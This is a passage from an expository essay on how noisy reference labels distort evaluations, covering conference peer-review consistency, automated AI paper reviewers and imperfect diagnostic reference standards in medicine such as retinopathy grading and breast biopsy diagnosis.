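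Other splits are harder to excuse. Sometimes one committee missed a serious problem that the other found, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work, and so was wrong about a matter of fact. In other cases, both committees knew the same facts but weighed them differently.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a review score is individual opinion. They modelled each score as the sum of the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. After they adjusted for harshness and generosity, shared quality and particular opinion each accounted for about half of the remaining variation.

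This estimate may overstate how consistent the reviewers were. If half of the variation in single scores reflects common quality, the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at about 0.75, because averaging partly cancels individual opinions, but they correlated at only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence regard the two results as consistent, but their 50% applies to single reviewers and the 0.55 to averages. One possible explanation for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, so some of the "common" quality was specific to that committee.

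Co-authors know their papers best, but when the 2021 organisers asked them to rank the papers they had written together, they disagreed about a third of the time on which was better. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' preferences across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer preferred one of two papers, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time, while 50% would be expected by chance.

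The best defence of the committees is that "Should NeurIPS accept this paper?" may have no single right answer, especially near the threshold, so two sensible committees can disagree without either being wrong. But this defence also weakens the case for treating their decisions as ground truth, because a gold label is supposed to record a fact about the paper.

### Estimating the noise without a second committee

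Repeating hundreds of reviews takes a lot of work, and Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, tried to estimate the result from public data instead. The data covered 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Huang's model treats each review score as a mixture of the paper's hidden quality and the reviewer's noise. Quality accounted for 38% to 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year. A second model, fitted to real decisions, predicts acceptance or rejection from a committee's scores. Huang then simulated two committees for every paper. With the number of reviewers ICLR used each year, the two committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers.

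Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers and adjusting for the acceptance rate. The real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of papers. Simulated committees of three disagreed on 24.0%, within the margin of error, but committees of four disagreed on only 21.9%, which is outside it. Four was probably the usual number at NeurIPS that year, so the model seems to make committees too consistent. One likely reason is that ICLR publishes scores after discussion. When reviewers persuade one another, the model attributes their agreement to the paper itself. Leaving chance out of the final decision could also explain the gap, since including it raised the disagreement rate for committees of four to 25.7%.

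The check detects some errors better than others. When Huang assumed that quality explained 70% of the variation, simulated disagreement fell to 11.5%, far below the real figure, but an assumption of only 20% still fitted the experiment. ICLR reviewers could therefore be considerably noisier than the model estimates without this check detecting it.

Many researchers suspect that reviewing has become more random as conferences have grown, but there is no clear sign of this at ICLR, where submissions rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. When Huang simulated two reviewers per paper in every year and left out withdrawn papers, disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. But authors were withdrawing more papers, up to a quarter by 2025. Most of these were weak papers that any two committees would reject, so leaving them out makes the remaining decisions look less stable. With them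 included, the rise shrank to 0.21 points a year, too little to distinguish from no change. Estimates based on actual reviewer numbers, which rose from three to four in 2021, show no significant trend either. With only nine yearly figures, the analysis could easily miss a slow change, and Huang wrote the analysis plan after starting to fit the models. Still, Beygelzimer and colleagues also found no sign that decisions became noisier between 2014 and 2021, while submissions grew more than fivefold.

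The ICLR data also suggest that a coarse rating scale can increase agreement among reviewers without making acceptances more repeatable. In 2020, reviewers could choose from only four scores, and 23.7% of papers received the same score from every reviewer, compared with 4.7% to 13.1% in other years. Yet Huang estimates that a second committee of two would have rejected 45% of the papers accepted in 2020, one of the highest figures in the series, although this is partly due to where the four scores fell around the acceptance threshold.

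### Do the scores predict a paper's influence?

Two committees could agree perfectly and both be wrong, as Cortes and Lawrence illustrate with committees that accept papers with long reference lists. They argue that if reviewers must make mistakes, it is better for them to make different ones, because a consistent mistake would shut out the same kind of paper every time.

Cortes and Lawrence tested whether the 2014 scores measured anything beyond the reviewers' own opinions by checking how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so they found no relationship. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere. For these the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but clearly above zero.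 One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

That conclusion needs some caution because the accepted papers, like the Navy's combat pilots, had already passed selection. A score that separates good papers from bad ones overall may look useless within the top quarter. The rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could find may also differ from those they couldn't.

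But among the accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated with citations at 0.25, and a separate yes-or-no rating of potential impact correlated at 0.16. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers find easier to cite.

Citations are a poor measure of quality. They miss a paper's use in industry and public policy, and they don't directly measure rigour or originality, which reviewers were supposed to judge along with likely influence. *APRES* (2026), which describes an AI system for revising papers, also uses citations as a proxy for impact, but warns that they depend on how many people work on a topic, when the paper appears and how much its authors promote it on social media.

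The system searched for a scoring guide that would predict citations and found one that was much more accurate than human review scores. Its average error was about two citations, compared with nearly five for the human scores and 5.3 for guessing the average. The system then rewrote papers to raise their predicted impact, with instructions not to change the scientific content. Predicted impact rose, and in 287 of 364 cases most human readers preferred the new version. If a rewrite can raise the score without any new result, the score partly measures presentation. A reviewer who ignores citations may therefore judge science better than a model that predicts them well.

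### Conference decisions as ground truth for an AI reviewer

AI developers have nonetheless used these verdicts as an answer key. The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, comes up with research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. To grade the papers cheaply, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built an automated reviewer, which they describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. A language model writes five reviews using NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as area chair and decides whether to accept the paper. The researchers compared its decisions with ICLR's, which they call "ground truth data", and compared the result with the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

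Lu and colleagues' main measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. The human figure comes from scoring one NeurIPS committee against the other. The second committee accepted 99 of the first one's 206 acceptances (48%) and rejected 462 of its 558 rejections (83%). The average of these two shares is about the 66% they report.

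| | Second NeurIPS committee | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Share of rejected papers it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The 2025 papers are the cleaner test because the model could not have seen the decisions on them in training. By this measure, the automated reviewer used only the paper and predicted a committee's decisions about as well as another committee did.

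The automated reviewer made very different mistakes from the second NeurIPS committee, though. The committee rejected half of the papers that the first committee had accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. A conference that adopted the automated reviewer would therefore accept many papers it now rejects. The reviewer's plain accuracy on the 2017–2024 papers was 65%, which a program that rejected every paper would have matched.

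The *F1 score* combines the share of accepted papers that a reviewer finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct. Lu and colleagues emphasise that the automated reviewer beats humans on this score, and an earlier version of the work, *The AI Scientist* (2024), called such a result "superhuman". But F1 also rises when a larger share of the papers in the test were accepted. Random decisions scored 0.47 on the 2017–2024 ICLR papers used to test the automated reviewer, almost as high as the humans' 0.49. The humans, however, reviewed NeurIPS papers, where acceptances were rarer and random decisions would score only about 0.35. So the automated reviewer beat chance by 0.15 and the humans by 0.14, almost the same margin. *GUIDE* (2025), which presents another AI reviewer, uses the same human baseline and also notes that the two conferences had different acceptance rates.

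Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the papers came from different pools and that the comparison is inexact. They argue that no other comparison is possible because ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that publishes all its decisions. It would be fairer to run the automated reviewer on the 882 papers that two committees judged, but this would need the organisers' help because the reviews of most rejected NeurIPS papers are confidential.

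Even that test would measure agreement with committees. Because of attenuation, a model could match one committee better than the other does without having more information about the papers. The committees' average scores correlate at 0.59, so a model's correlation with one committee could be as high as about 0.77. Bao and colleagues trained models on scientists' ratings of research ideas and reported that the models picked the preferred idea more often than 61% of the time, the rate at which human reviewers agree about papers. Attenuation could explain this result too, and the two figures come from different tasks.

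Sakana AI says the automated reviewer seems "as reliable as human reviewers" at scoring new AI papers. Lu and colleagues used it to grade papers that The AI Scientist wrote with different underlying models, and found that newer models produced higher-scoring papers. But they had tested the reviewer under different conditions, on ICLR papers written overwhelmingly by people. The AI Scientist's papers had faults such as inaccurate citations and experiments that did not implement the stated idea, and a reviewer that passes half of the papers ICLR rejects might miss many of these. The upward trend is probably real, since newer models are better at coding and writing, but the scores don't show how much of it comes from better science.

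Lu and colleagues got some independent evidence by submitting three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop, with the organisers' permission. Human reviewers gave one of them 6, 7 and 6, scores that made acceptance likely at a workshop that took 70% of submissions. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Three papers are too few to check the automated reviewer's error rate, and one committee's decision to accept a paper is often not repeated by another.

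### Rating the criticisms instead of the verdict

Two reviewers can recommend rejection for different reasons, one sound and one mistaken. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, therefore examined the criticisms in reviews instead of the verdicts. They split human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 criticisms, which 45 scientists from the relevant fields spent 469 hours rating. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged its significance, and if it was at least slightly significant, they judged whether it came with enough evidence.

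The scientists also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more factual mistakes than the best human, but more of their correct points were important:

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
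| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in the last column was statistically significant. These results are much more informative than whether an AI reviewer matches an accept-or-reject decision, because they separate the reviewer's strengths from its weaknesses. An author could use them to decide which AI comments to double-check.

The comparison may still favour the AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper and regard this as a stricter bar, but a reviewer with only five can leave out the trivial ones. Human reviewers listed as many points as they liked, including small corrections that lower their share of significant criticisms. The AI reviewers also had to support each criticism with quotations, while human reviewers did not.

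Kim and colleagues also found that two AI reviewers of the same paper made essentially the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. A panel of AI reviewers would therefore look more reliable than a human panel, but part of its agreement would come from the models detecting and missing the same things.

The ratings of the criticisms are expert opinions too, and a second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time (kappa 0.28, AC1 0.82), on significance 59.9% (kappa 0.31, AC1 0.44) and on evidence 88.0% (kappa 0.12, AC1 0.86). The kappas are low, but Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because most criticisms were correct and well supported.

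But the rare label matters most here, since an author most needs to know which criticisms are wrong. The formula for upheld acceptances also applies to these verdicts. The published agreement and kappa imply that the scientists called about 11% of the criticisms incorrect, if both used the label equally often. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time. For "insufficient evidence", the rate was below one in five. *CLAIMCHECK* (2025) found similarly low agreement when researchers judged whether reviewers' criticisms of machine-learning papers were valid, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18.

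The scientists' ratings are therefore much better for comparing reviewers than for deciding whether a particular criticism is right. Random disagreement tends to average out over hundreds of criticisms, and it would more likely shrink a real gap between GPT-5.2 and the best human than create a false one. A bias that the scientists share, such as overrating criticisms that have three quotations attached, would not average out. Papers with planted errors could help detect such a bias, because the experimenters would know which criticisms were correct before any scientist rated them.

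## Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers often have to score a new test against a reference standard that they know is sometimes wrong. Statisticians have worked out how its errors affect the score. The effect depends mostly on whether the test and the reference standard are wrong about the same patients.

### How a perfect test can score 50%

Suppose a new test for a disease is always right. Researchers try it on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and score it against a reference standard with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The reference standard detects 90 of the ill patients, misses the other 10, and wrongly labels 90 of the 900 healthy patients as ill.

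| | Reference positive | Reference negative |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive (the 100 ill patients) | 90 | 10 |
| Test negative (the 900 healthy patients) | 90 | 810 |

The researchers treat the 180 patients in the first column as ill. The test was positive for 90 of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 50%. It was negative for 810 of the 820 patients in the second column, so its apparent specificity is 98.8%. All 100 of the test's apparent errors are errors in the reference standard.

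The same reasoning works for any test. Let *p* be the prevalence, Se and Sp the test's true sensitivity and specificity, and Seᵣ and Spᵣ those of the reference standard. Assume that the two methods' errors are independent. A patient can then get two positive results in two ways. Either the patient is ill and both methods detect it, with probability *p*·Se·Seᵣ, or the patient is healthy and both raise a false alarm, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)(1 − Spᵣ). Dividing the sum by the share of all patients whom the reference standard marks positive gives:

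apparent sensitivity = [*p*·Se·Seᵣ + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)(1 − Spᵣ)] / [*p*·Seᵣ + (1 − *p*)(1 − Spᵣ)]

The same steps for negative results give:

apparent specificity = [(1 − *p*)·Sp·Spᵣ + *p*(1 − Se)(1 − Seᵣ)] / [(1 − *p*)·Spᵣ + *p*(1 − Seᵣ)]

Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, extend this reasoning to any number of tests.

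The first formula is easier to understand as an average. If *q* is the share of reference-positive patients who are truly ill, then:

apparent sensitivity = *q*·Se + (1 − *q*)(1 − Sp)

The ill patients in this group test positive at the rate Se, and the healthy ones at the false-alarm rate, 1 − Sp. Any useful test is positive more often for ill people than for healthy ones, so including the healthy patients always lowers apparent sensitivity. By the same argument, apparent specificity can only be lower than true specificity. Independent errors in the reference standard therefore make a good test look worse than it is.

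For a perfect test, apparent sensitivity equals *q*, which depends only on the reference standard and the prevalence. With the reference standard above, apparent sensitivity would be 90% if half the patients were ill and about 8% if one in a hundred were. Researchers who moved the test from a specialist clinic to a screening programme might wrongly conclude that it had stopped working.

An imperfect reference standard may have made a screening test for anal cancer look less accurate than it was. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, reanalysed data from patients with HIV whose doctors had examined loose cells for precancerous changes and compared the results with biopsies. Measured against the biopsies, the cell test had a sensitivity of 65%. But earlier research had put the biopsy's own sensitivity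 at 74% and its specificity at 91%. If the two methods err independently, the cell test's true sensitivity was 89%. That figure is too high if the two methods tend to miss the same patients.

### When the test makes the same mistakes

A test that copies the reference standard, including its mistakes, would miss the same ten ill patients and raise a false alarm for the same 90 healthy ones. Its true sensitivity and specificity would both be 90%, but both would appear to be 100%. Anyone who compared the two tests by their apparent scores would choose this one over the perfect test.

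Most tests share some of the reference standard's errors. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% and a reference standard with 90% for both. If their errors were independent, the test's apparent sensitivity would fall to 68% and its apparent specificity to 77% at a prevalence of 30%. In one scenario, however, the test missed seven in ten of the ill patients whom the reference standard missed, compared with two in ten under independence. It also wrongly flagged seven in ten of the healthy patients whom the reference standard wrongly flagged. With these shared errors, the apparent sensitivity is 82% and the apparent specificity 85%, both slightly above the true 80%.

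Errors that a test shares with the reference standard raise its score, and enough of them will raise it above the test's true accuracy. Menten and Lesaffre note that an imperfect reference standard also distorts comparisons between two tests. The test that shares more errors with the reference standard gets an advantage unrelated to how many patients it diagnoses correctly.

A study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic may contain both kinds of error. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes how researchers scored chest CT scans against a single PCR test, which can miss early infections. The scans had an apparent sensitivity of 97% and an apparent specificity of 25%. If a scan revealed an infection that the PCR test had missed, it counted as a false alarm, which would make the specificity too low. If both missed an early infection, the scan counted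 as a correct negative, which would make the sensitivity too high. The researchers acknowledged both possible biases.

Errors are more likely to be independent when two methods work in different ways, such as a blood test and a scan. An AI system trained on radiologists' labels and scored against the labels of similar radiologists is more like a test that copies the reference standard's errors. Its score may be too high for that reason, or too low if the system has learned to detect things the radiologists miss, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

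### Incorporation bias and verification bias

Sometimes the test being evaluated helps set the reference standard, which researchers call *incorporation bias*. In one example from Pavlou and colleagues, researchers tested how well X-rays and CT scans detect failing shunts, the tubes that drain excess fluid from the brain. They counted a shunt as failing if neurosurgeons decided to operate on it, but the surgeons had seen the images before deciding. A worrying scan could lead to an operation, which then counted as evidence that the scan was accurate. Pavlou and colleagues consider this standard reasonable because no independent one existed, but it probably made the scans look more sensitive than they were.

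The effect can be large. Suppose a test is no better than a coin toss, and doctors adopt its result in 40% of cases and reach the correct diagnosis in the rest. The test will match their diagnoses in all of the first group and half of the second, so it will seem 70% accurate.

Knowing the test's result can bias the people who interpret the reference standard. A positive result, for example, may lead them to search harder for signs of disease. Pavlou and colleagues mention a study that compared ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins. The study did not indicate that anyone had read the venograms independently of the ultrasound results.

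Evaluations of AI can build the test into the reference standard more directly. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the people who grade eye photographs for a national screening programme. Retina specialists adjudicated some of the images. For the rest, if the algorithm and the human grader agreed, their grade became the reference standard. This saves specialists a lot of work, but when both make the same mistake on an unadjudicated image, it counts as correct for both. Suppose the algorithm and the grader each misjudge 10% of images. If half of these mistakes are shared and nobody adjudicates them, each will appear to misjudge only 5%.

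*Verification bias* arises when researchers check only some of the results, or check some more carefully than others. Suppose 1,000 women with breast symptoms have a mammogram, and 100 of them have cancer. The mammogram detects 80 of the cancers and raises a false alarm for 45 of the 900 other women, which gives it a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Doctors then take a biopsy from every woman with a positive mammogram but from only one in five of the others, chosen at random:

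| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram positive, biopsy taken | 80 | 45 |
| Mammogram negative, biopsy taken | 4 | 171 |

If researchers count only the women who had a biopsy, the sensitivity rises to 95% (80 of 84) and the specificity falls to 79% (171 of 216). This happens because most of the women whose cancers were missed, and most of the healthy women whom the mammogram correctly cleared, did not have one. A company whose clinicians mainly review the chats that a safety classifier has flagged will get similarly distorted figures, unless it adjusts for the unreviewed chats.

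Doctors can also follow the women with negative mammograms over time instead of taking a biopsy. This is kinder to the patients, but a slow-growing cancer may not appear before the study ends, in which case the missed cancer counts as a correct negative result. If follow-up revealed only ten of the 20 missed cancers, the mammogram's apparent sensitivity would be 89%. The length of follow-up also mattered in a review of MRI scans for early multiple sclerosis, cited by Pavlou and colleagues, where it ranged from seven months to 14 years. The shorter studies tended to overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity. Patients who fell ill after a short study ended would have counted as healthy, whatever their scans had shown.

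### What adjudication corrects

Discussion among experts can remove some errors from a reference standard before anyone uses it. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured how many errors it removed in grading diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade photographs of the back of the eye as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, based on signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels) and small haemorrhages. Earlier studies had reported kappas of only 0.40 to 0.65 for agreement between graders.

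Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs independently, then discussed every image on which they had disagreed until they reached a consensus. Three general ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussions, graded the same images. The table shows how well each method detected moderate or worse disease, with the specialists' consensus as the reference standard:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
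|---|---|---|
| Individual retina specialists | 74–82% | 99% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Individual ophthalmologists | 75–76% | 98–99% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

By consensus, the specialists found moderate or worse disease in 210 images. Their majority vote had missed 25 of these, grading 22 of the 25 as showing no disease. Discussion changed 113 of the majority grades, raising 97 of them. A likely reason is that a specialist who alone notices a lesion would be outvoted, but in a discussion can point it out so that the others can look again.

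The specialists' figures are somewhat inflated because they helped set the consensus they were measured against, a form of incorporation bias. The ophthalmologists had no such advantage. The specialists also did not discuss images they had all graded alike, so any mistake all three made is still in the labels.

The ophthalmologists' majority vote differed from the consensus on 193 images, and a retina specialist reviewed each one to find the cause. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 69 (36%). Another 39 (20%) involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens, and in 33 of those the ophthalmologists had given the higher grade, presumably because they mistook the artefact for a lesion. In 30 cases (16%), the two groups disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can decide whether an eye is graded mild or moderate.

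These are mostly questions of fact that a second look can settle. But the specialists also found that the written definitions did not always clearly separate one grade from the next. For example, an image with many haemorrhages might be moderate or severe. They agreed on more precise definitions, and each said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice. Part of their final agreement therefore came from adopting the same conventions rather than from learning more about the patient.

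### How the labels changed an algorithm's score

The choice of reference standard would have mattered to anyone testing an algorithm on these images. An algorithm that always matched the specialists' consensus would have had an apparent sensitivity of 85% for moderate or worse disease if scored against the ophthalmologists' majority vote. It would have graded 31 of the 207 images that the ophthalmologists called positive as below moderate, as the consensus did.

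Krause and colleagues scored three versions of a real algorithm against the specialists' majority vote and against their consensus. Their measure was the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that the algorithm gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen image without it. For moderate or worse disease, the results were:

| Reference standard | Original version | With sharper images | With all improvements |
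|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The final version scored the same on both sets of labels, but the apparent source of its improvement differed. Sharper images produced about three-quarters of the total improvement when measured against the majority vote, but only about two-fifths when measured against the consensus. By the consensus labels, most of the improvement came from the other changes, which included more training data and a new model design. Some of these gaps are small enough that they could be partly due to chance, since only 210 images had moderate or worse disease.

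For mild or worse disease, the difference was in the opposite direction. Sharper images improved the AUC by only about 0.01 when the researchers used the majority vote as the reference standard, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when they used the consensus. A microaneurysm might fill one pixel or less in the original low-resolution images, and nearly seven in the sharper ones. An algorithm that begins to detect such lesions scores little better against labels that often omit them, because its correct detections count as false alarms. The low-resolution algorithm and the hurried grader would tend to miss the same lesions. This explanation fits the formulas, although Krause and colleagues did not test it directly.

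They had also used adjudicated grades for 3,737 other images to choose the final algorithm's settings. This used the specialists' time efficiently, because those images were a tiny fraction of the development data. But some of the gain could therefore come from the algorithm learning the conventions of specialists who worked under the same procedure.

Few developers set their reference standard this carefully. *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images*, a systematic review, lists the reference standards behind several retinopathy algorithms. One study used a single ophthalmologist's opinion of each image. Another had two ophthalmologists read each image, asked a senior colleague to settle their disagreements, and repeated a fifth of the readings as a check, so a sensitivity of 90% would not mean the same thing in both studies.

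### Whether a second panel would agree

Krause and colleagues used one panel, which left open whether other specialists would have reached the same consensus. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019) had five panels of three retina specialists adjudicate the same 499 images. One panel met in person. In the other four, the specialists worked remotely and took turns reviewing each contested image until they agreed. Two of the remote panels gave only a grade, while the other two also used a rubric based on the features visible in the image.

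The remote panels' grades agreed closely with the in-person panel's, with weighted kappas of 0.921 to 0.963. The panels that used the rubric needed fewer rounds to settle their disagreements, but their labels were not consistently closer to the in-person panel's, since they had both the highest and the lowest of the four kappas.

This is much better than the NeurIPS committees achieved, and the task explains much of the difference. The specialists all saw the same photograph, and the grade depends on lesions that they can point out to each other. They also had similar training and an established scale, and each panel continued until it resolved its disagreements. A conference committee has to weigh a paper's originality against its flaws, which no one can settle just by looking more closely.

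The weighted kappa also makes the labels look a little more interchangeable than they are. It weights disagreements by squared distance, so on a five-point scale a one-point disagreement counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point one. In Krause and colleagues' data, the specialists' majority vote and their consensus had a weighted kappa of 0.91, yet the vote missed 12% of the images with moderate or worse disease. Panels with a weighted kappa of 0.92 could still disagree about quite a few patients near the threshold for moderate disease.

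Panels could agree perfectly and still be wrong, because they can only judge what is in the photograph. Krause and colleagues acknowledge this problem for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Doctors normally need stereoscopic images, or a scan that shows the retina in cross-section, to diagnose it properly. The graders had only flat photographs, so they looked instead for hard exudates, fatty deposits that often accompany the swelling. Even a careful panel would therefore mislabel an eye with swelling but no deposits.

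The specialists also had to decide how close to the centre a deposit must be to count. Some had started with a limit of two disc diameters (the optic disc is where the nerve leaves the eye) and others with one. The final standard for the test images used one disc diameter, while the standard for the images used to choose the algorithm's settings used two. Either rule is easy to apply consistently, but they can give the same eye different labels.

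### Borderline biopsies

Breast biopsies are often hard to diagnose. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 practising pathologists from eight American states to diagnose 60 of 240 cases each, using one slide per case, for a total of 6,900 readings. Three internationally recognised experts had set the reference diagnoses, first independently and then in four full-day meetings.

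The diagnoses fell into four categories. Between harmless tissue and invasive cancer are *atypia*, in which the cells look abnormal but are not cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill a milk duct but have not spread beyond it. The table gives the share of readings that matched the reference diagnosis:

| Reference diagnosis | 115 pathologists | The three experts before discussion |
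|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |
| All cases | 75.3% | 90.3% |

The pathologists agreed with the experts about nearly every invasive cancer but fewer than half of the cases of atypia. They called atypia benign in 35% of readings and something worse in 17%. The overall agreement rate of 75.3% is a poor guide to ordinary practice, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases. Atypia made up 30% of their cases but 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice.

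The experts' advantage on atypia is probably smaller than it looks, since they were compared with a consensus they had written. They agreed unanimously on only 75% of cases before the meetings. Elmore and colleagues also state that no evidence shows the experts' diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the other pathologists' do. The consensus differed from the most common diagnosis among the 115 pathologists on 17 cases, but using the most common diagnosis instead in those cases hardly changed the results.

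The conditions were harder than in a hospital, where pathologists usually have several slides and can order special stains or ask for a second opinion. The participants also had no shared written definitions. Better conditions would probably have improved agreement, but careless reading alone is unlikely to explain the poor result for atypia. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists re-read their own cases after six months. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS, but only 53% of atypia, which is barely above the 48% agreement with the expert panel.

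Elmore and colleagues describe breast tissue as a continuum from benign to malignant, on which pathologists impose boundaries. This suggests that discussion will help more when experts have overlooked something than when they disagree about where a boundary lies. Two of the three experts in the study had missed a tiny spot of invasive cancer, but they confirmed it when they looked again in the meeting, just as the retina specialists could confirm a microaneurysm. With atypia, pathologists may all have seen the same cells and still disagree about whether they are abnormal enough for the diagnosis.

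In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues, 2024), thirteen breast experts from the United Kingdom and Ireland judged whether atypia was present in ten biopsies. Low agreement was to be expected, because the researchers had picked biopsies on which an earlier group had failed to agree. The experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.22 at first and about 0.6 after discussion at two meetings.

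Agreement rose, but the majority did not always win over the rest. In one case, the experts favoured atypia by ten to three before the meetings and rejected it by six to three afterwards. Although attendance had fallen to nine, at least three experts must have changed their minds. Another case stayed nearly even, at seven to six before the meetings and five to four after them. The experts also disagreed on what counted as evidence. Some took a loss of the cells' usual orientation as a sign of atypia, and others as a sign of its absence.

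The label affects the patient's care. Under British screening guidelines, women with this type of atypia have another procedure to remove tissue, followed by annual mammograms for five years if it finds no cancer. Women without atypia return to routine screening. But later outcomes could not show which experts had been right in this study, because all ten women had a benign result from the further procedure and a normal first mammogram afterwards.

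A diagnosis can also meet every accepted criterion and still be a poor guide to harm. *Lost in digitization*, a systematic review of digital pathology, distinguishes overdiagnosis from a false positive on the grounds that an overdiagnosed abnormality does meet the pathological definition of a disease, even if it would never have troubled the patient. The label is then right about what the slide shows but may be wrong about whether the patient needs treatment, however many pathologists endorse it.

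### Five AI tools in a hospital

This kind of gap may have affected the five AI tools that Lebovitz and colleagues observed. The tools scored well against expert labels but then disappointed the hospital that tried them. After the trials, the hospital's managers started to ask where the labels had come from and how certain the experts could have been.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing "know-what" from "know-how". Know-what is the answer an expert gives, such as a diagnosis, and a label can record it. Know-how is what the expert does to reach a sound decision when the answer is uncertain. For example, a pathologist with a borderline slide can order another stain, and a doctor can examine the patient again. A developer who collects one verdict per image records none of this work, so a tool can reproduce the verdicts and still give little help in the cases where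 doctors most want it.

The study followed how managers made decisions and did not measure how often the labels were wrong. But once the managers understood how the labels differed from their doctors' practice, they could judge each tool's risks and benefits more clearly.

### What researchers now have to report

Much of this would be easier to detect if studies explained how they made their labels. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, set out what such studies should disclose. They consulted more than 240 people and added or changed 18 items in the general 2015 STARD guidelines.

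Several items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* concern the reference standard. Researchers should describe it in enough detail for others to repeat it, and explain why they chose it if alternatives exist. They should say who annotated the data, how experienced the annotators were, and whether they worked during normal care or afterwards. They should also say whether the people who set the reference standard knew the AI system's results, which would help readers spot incorporation bias. Finally, they should report how much time passed between the test and the reference standard, and whether patients had any treatment in between.

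Researchers should also explain how they handled unclear results, because this can change the score noticeably. Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis of heart scans in which the AUC was 0.93 when researchers counted unreadable scans as errors, and 0.96 to 0.99 when they treated them in other ways. The 1,813 photographs in Krause and colleagues' study were the readable ones from a set of 1,958.

The 2024 update of the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* asks researchers to write "reference standard" instead of "ground truth".

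These rules require disclosure but set no minimum quality. A study that relies on a single grader can comply by saying so. STARD-AI has no item specifically requiring researchers to report agreement between annotators or estimate how often the reference standard is wrong, although they should discuss possible sources of bias. Compliance is also imperfect. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review of papers that cited CLAIM. More than half mentioned following it but gave no proof. When the reviewers checked authors' claims item by item, an average of 81% were valid.

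## Expert-written answer keys that turned out to be wrong

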